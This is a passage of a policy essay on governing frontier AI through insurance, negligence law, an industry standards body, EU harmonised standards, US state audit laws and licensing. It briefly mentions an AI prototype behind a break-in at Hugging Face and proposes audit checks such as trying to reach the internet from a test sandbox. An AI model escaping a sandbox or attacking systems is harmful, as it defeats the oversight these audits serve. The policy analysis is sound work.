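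Buyers mostly protect themselves, though. The hospital group cares whether the agent damages its records, but has little reason to pay extra for tests of whether strangers could use the same model to attack another hospital. Purchasing conditions also have less influence over a model that nobody buys, such as the OpenAI prototype behind the break-in at Hugging Face. A government is better placed to set conditions that cover the whole developer, because it has reason to protect both hospitals.

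An insurer can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, sent its own inspectors to the boilers it insured, because it would have to pay if one exploded. An insurer that inspected AI developers would also lose money if its inspections were lax, but a certification body that a developer chooses and pays may attract customers that way.

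Insurance works best for moderate losses, because every policy has a limit. Suppose a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, which is an expected cost to society of $1 billion a year. If the policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer's expected loss is only $500,000 a year, so it would not spend much more than that on prevention. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there have been no such disasters to learn from. They could still do a lot to make deleted databases and minor break-ins less common.

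### Lawsuits

People harmed by a developer can sue it. In a typical negligence case, they must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A standard helps a court decide what reasonable care is. If the standard required a network check before every hacking test and the developer skipped the check, the owner of a website that the agent then attacked would have a much easier case.

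A developer that followed the standard could cite its compliance in its defence, but it might still lose. In 1932, a US appeals court considered the loss of two coal barges in a storm. The tugs towing them had no working radio and had missed the weather warnings. Few tugs carried reliable sets at the time, but the court held the tugs' owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

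A legislature can go further and give developers who follow the standard some protection from liability. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026), an earlier version of California's SB 813 could have protected developers of certified models through a legal presumption. The version that became law in September 2026 gives them much less protection. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard that the state has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

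Treating compliance as relevant evidence is safer than making it a shield against liability until people have some experience of how good the audits are. Supporters of a shield can argue that it would give developers a strong reason to volunteer for audits, which the weaker rule may not. But it would also give them a strong reason to find the most lenient auditor, and the victims of a badly run company would lose their claims.

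Liability also shares a weakness with insurance, because a company can lose only what it has. A company worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm bears only a tenth of the cost. Victims may also struggle to prove causation when a criminal used the model but could have used a different one. And if a developer expects claimants' lawyers to read its register of near misses, it may record fewer. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by keeping near-miss reports out of court. US law already bars claimants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident in a damages suit.

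### An industry that polices itself

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to test the most advanced models before release. AI companies would pay for it, but independent experts would hold most of its board seats. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

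OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of an AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, explains that the companies had wanted oversight, but a draft executive order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

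Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The companies had not decided whether it would test models itself or who would have to join. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that its enforcement powers were also undecided and that the founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by 4 December 2026.

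The model for the authority is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates US brokers and can fine them or ban them from the industry. Brokers have to take FINRA seriously because US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it, and a broker that left would have to close most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

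US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Teams that include engineers from other companies regularly visit each plant and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives hear them in front of their peers, and the industry's insurer uses them in setting premiums. INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. Every utility also knows that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. US law would also require them all to contribute if the damage exceeded that plant's own insurance.

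Even this was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a scathing letter about its management, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more force once the government had closed the plant.

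| | FINRA | INPO | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | nearly every firm that trades securities for the public, by law | every company that runs a US nuclear power plant | undecided, though Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be in the first round |
| What a careless member can lose | money, or the right to do business | cheaper insurance and the respect of its peers | undecided |
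| Government agency behind it | Securities and Exchange Commission | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | none |

AI developers are partly affected by one another's failures, since a break-in at one company leads to demands for rules on all of them. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and sharing a technique that makes a model safer may also reveal how the model works. In the 1980s, by contrast, most utilities had regional monopolies, so a plant manager could teach a neighbouring utility how to prevent a leak without losing customers.

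Coordination between competitors also creates legal risk. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development, and the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that the regular meetings planned under the accord may raise similar concerns. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

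Gomez has a point, because if three companies decide which models count as "frontier" and which auditors may examine them, they can write rules that suit their own products and burden everyone else's. A law could address both problems by giving the authority limited permission to set safety rules, opening membership to all developers, and letting a government agency reject any rule. The authority would then be much more like FINRA. Without such a law, buyers and insurers could still give it some power by refusing to deal with developers it expelled.

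### How European law uses standards

Harmonised standards are voluntary in the EU, but companies have an incentive to follow them. Once the European Commission has published a reference to a standard, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat it as complying with the parts of the law that the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. A company that uses its own methods has to show that they meet the law's requirements, which usually costs more and leaves more room for argument.

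EN 18286 now gives a presumption of conformity with the quality-management rules on high-risk systems, but no equivalent standard exists for general-purpose models. Until one does, developers may rely on the Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code does not give them a presumption of conformity, but signatories can expect the Commission to focus on whether they keep its commitments. Developers that do not sign must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

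Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

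If a committee wrote a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, the standard would take over the Code's role and have more legal force. The committee's members would then largely decide what the law requires of a developer. The Commission should therefore be reluctant to accept a standard that lets developers choose their own limits.

### American laws on audits

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three laws as nearly identical. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most duties fall on developers with annual revenue over $500 million. These developers must write and publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. OpenAI supports the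 laws as the start of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Companies know the most about their models, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence. Governments then verify the companies' claims. This approach is meant to help lawmakers learn enough to write better rules later, without locking in bad ones now.

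Only Illinois requires an outside audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

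California has instead begun by setting rules for auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028, but it does not require any developer to hire one. AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) adds that the agency can remove auditors who break the rules from the register and refer them to the attorney general. MLex (2026) describes the two laws as a first step towards future audit requirements.

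| Law | Who has duties | What an auditor must check | Against which standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California, in force since January 2026 | developers of frontier models, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | nothing, as the law requires no audit | none, though the developer must describe how it uses national and international standards |
| SB 813, California, criteria due by January 2028 | the state agency, and auditors that want official designation | risks and controls, if a developer chooses to hire the auditor | methods that the auditor proposes, and standards that the state has yet to identify |
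| AB 1405, California, register due by January 2029 | anyone who sells or conducts covered audits of AI systems | whatever the audit concerns, under rules on independence and reporting | none of its own |
| SB 315, Illinois, audits from January 2028 | large developers, with the same thresholds as SB 53 | whether the developer complies, every year | the law itself, and largely the developer's own framework |
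| RAISE Act, New York, in force from January 2027 | large developers, with much the same thresholds | nothing, as the law requires no audit | none |

Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. In late October 2026 it was considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring say includes internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. In the meantime the states set the rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois has barred its cities and counties from regulating AI.

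### A duty to be audited, but against what?

If the first Illinois audit in 2028 were of the lax developer that released its model after seven of 20 beginners produced a workable attack plan, the auditor would probably have to report that the developer complied. The result was under the limit of ten in the framework on the developer's website, and the test is on file.

Two auditors might also examine the same developer in very different ways. One might read the procedure for isolating hacking tests and confirm that an engineer signed each record, while the other tries to open an outside web page from the test machine. If the law does not say how thorough the audit has to be, both could honestly call their work an independent audit, and the developer will probably prefer the cheaper one.

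California considered closing this gap by having a state commission write the standards. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 describes a minimum level for legal compliance and an advanced level for developers that went well beyond the minimum. The final law replaced the commission with working groups that help an existing agency identify standards. Auditors that apply for designation must propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods.

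According to Citizen Portal, a California Chamber of Commerce representative called AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors, "premature" and warned that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and breed distrust. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, which supports registration, compares AI auditors to the accountants who check large companies' books. The coalition says that NIST's voluntary framework is the only generally recognised one for AI risk. This claim overlooks ISO/IEC 42001, though neither document sets a limit on dangerous capabilities.

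The history of accounting gives both sides some support. From 1933, US law required companies that sold new securities to the public to publish audited accounts, although accountants had few agreed rules on how to audit. In 1938, investigators found that about $19 million of the assets of McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, did not exist. Its auditors had approved the accounts without inspecting the stock, which was not then a normal part of an audit. The profession soon made inspection standard, so the standard did follow the legal duty, but only after a fraud had exposed the gap.

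AI auditors can avoid some of that delay because they already know several things to check. The accountants erred by trusting records of a warehouse, as Anthropic did by trusting a description of a network. Before 2028, Illinois could write a short list of compulsory checks, including an attempt to reach the internet from a test machine and an unannounced drill in stopping a run, then adopt a full standard when one is ready. The American committee working on frontier AI might finish just before the first audits, but it could easily take until 2029.

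### Access, secrecy and choosing an easy auditor

An auditor who relies only on a contract has little protection. The developer can refuse her request for the logs of abandoned test runs and hire a less demanding auditor the next year. A law can make that refusal a violation. Illinois SB 315 has rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A standard could add a list of what access must include, such as network logs, computing bills, test environments and private interviews with staff.

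Finding competent auditors may be harder. Of the 18 people who wrote *Trust but Verify* or advised on it, one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the California office that receives incident reports. That is only one group, but developers, regulators and auditors seem to recruit from the same small pool. An early draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars it only during the audit. A longer ban would make auditors more independent but discourage some good candidates from becoming auditors. Virginia is studying whether to license auditors. Licensing would let a state test auditors' knowledge as well as record their names.

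Full audit reports can be dangerous to publish, because a list of a sandbox's weaknesses also shows how to break out of it. SB 813 has a sensible rule for the yearly reports that designated auditors send to the state. The auditors may remove details to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the original for five years. A similar rule would work for audits of developers. The regulator would get the complete report, and the public would get a table showing which requirements the developer met.

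Developers could also look for lenient rules. Under SB 813, a developer that chooses to be audited can pick the verifier whose methods suit it best, unless the agency requires all verifiers to meet a common minimum. Having a central body assign auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment, would remove that choice. Moving to another state or country helps a developer less if the law it wants to avoid covers everyone who sells in that market, as the EU's does. But a developer can sell in the EU and run its hacking tests in a country that has no rules on them. A certificate should therefore cover every site where the developer trains or tests its models, and a law should reject any certificate that omits a site.

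The revenue threshold protects small developers. If a thorough audit cost $2 million, it would take 0.4% of annual revenue at a company with $500 million, but 20% at one with $10 million. But the threshold also means that a company with revenue of $400 million could build a model just as dangerous as its larger rivals' and owe Illinois no audit. It would be better to base the audit requirement on the model's computing power and capabilities, and use revenue only to determine who pays. Large developers could contribute to a fund that covers most of the cost for small ones. This would also partly address Ferguson's concern that the leading companies want rules their competitors cannot afford.

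### Licences

Under a licensing system, a developer may not train or release a model until an authority approves, and it breaks the law by going ahead anyway, even if no one is harmed. TechCentral reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in June 2026 for a federal agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. Hassabis's plan would become a kind of licensing if passing the tests became compulsory.

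The FAA approves the design of an aircraft and separately approves the manufacturer's system for building every copy to that design. An AI licence could likewise have two parts. The developer would need a certificate showing that it runs its organisation according to a management-system standard, and each model above a threshold would have to stay within a regulator's limits on dangerous capabilities. Meeting one requirement would not excuse failing the other, so a developer that ignored its engineers could be refused a licence even if its models tested well.

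Licensing can prevent harm that fines and lawsuits can only punish, but it requires a lot of work that officials may not be able to do. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees carry out some checks on its behalf, partly because it cannot match their expertise. It had delegated to Boeing much of the review of the flight-control software that contributed to both 737 MAX crashes. An AI agency would compete for staff with some of the best-paid employers in the world. Delays could also be harmful. If each review took 30 days and a developer released four models a year, customers would wait a total of 120 days a year for them, including any that fixed security flaws.

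Critics worry about giving a government this much control over a technology that people use to write and publish. But governments may use such power even without a licensing system. TechCentral writes that the shutdown of the Fable 5 model, about a month before Hassabis published his plan, showed that Washington could switch off the most powerful models overnight. A licensing system with published criteria, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal would give developers more protection.

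The current US administration is unlikely to introduce licences, as Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". A later government that wanted to introduce them would need an agreed limit even more than an auditor does. Without one, if an official refused a licence because seven of 20 beginners had produced a workable plan, the developer would argue in court that no rule made seven too many.
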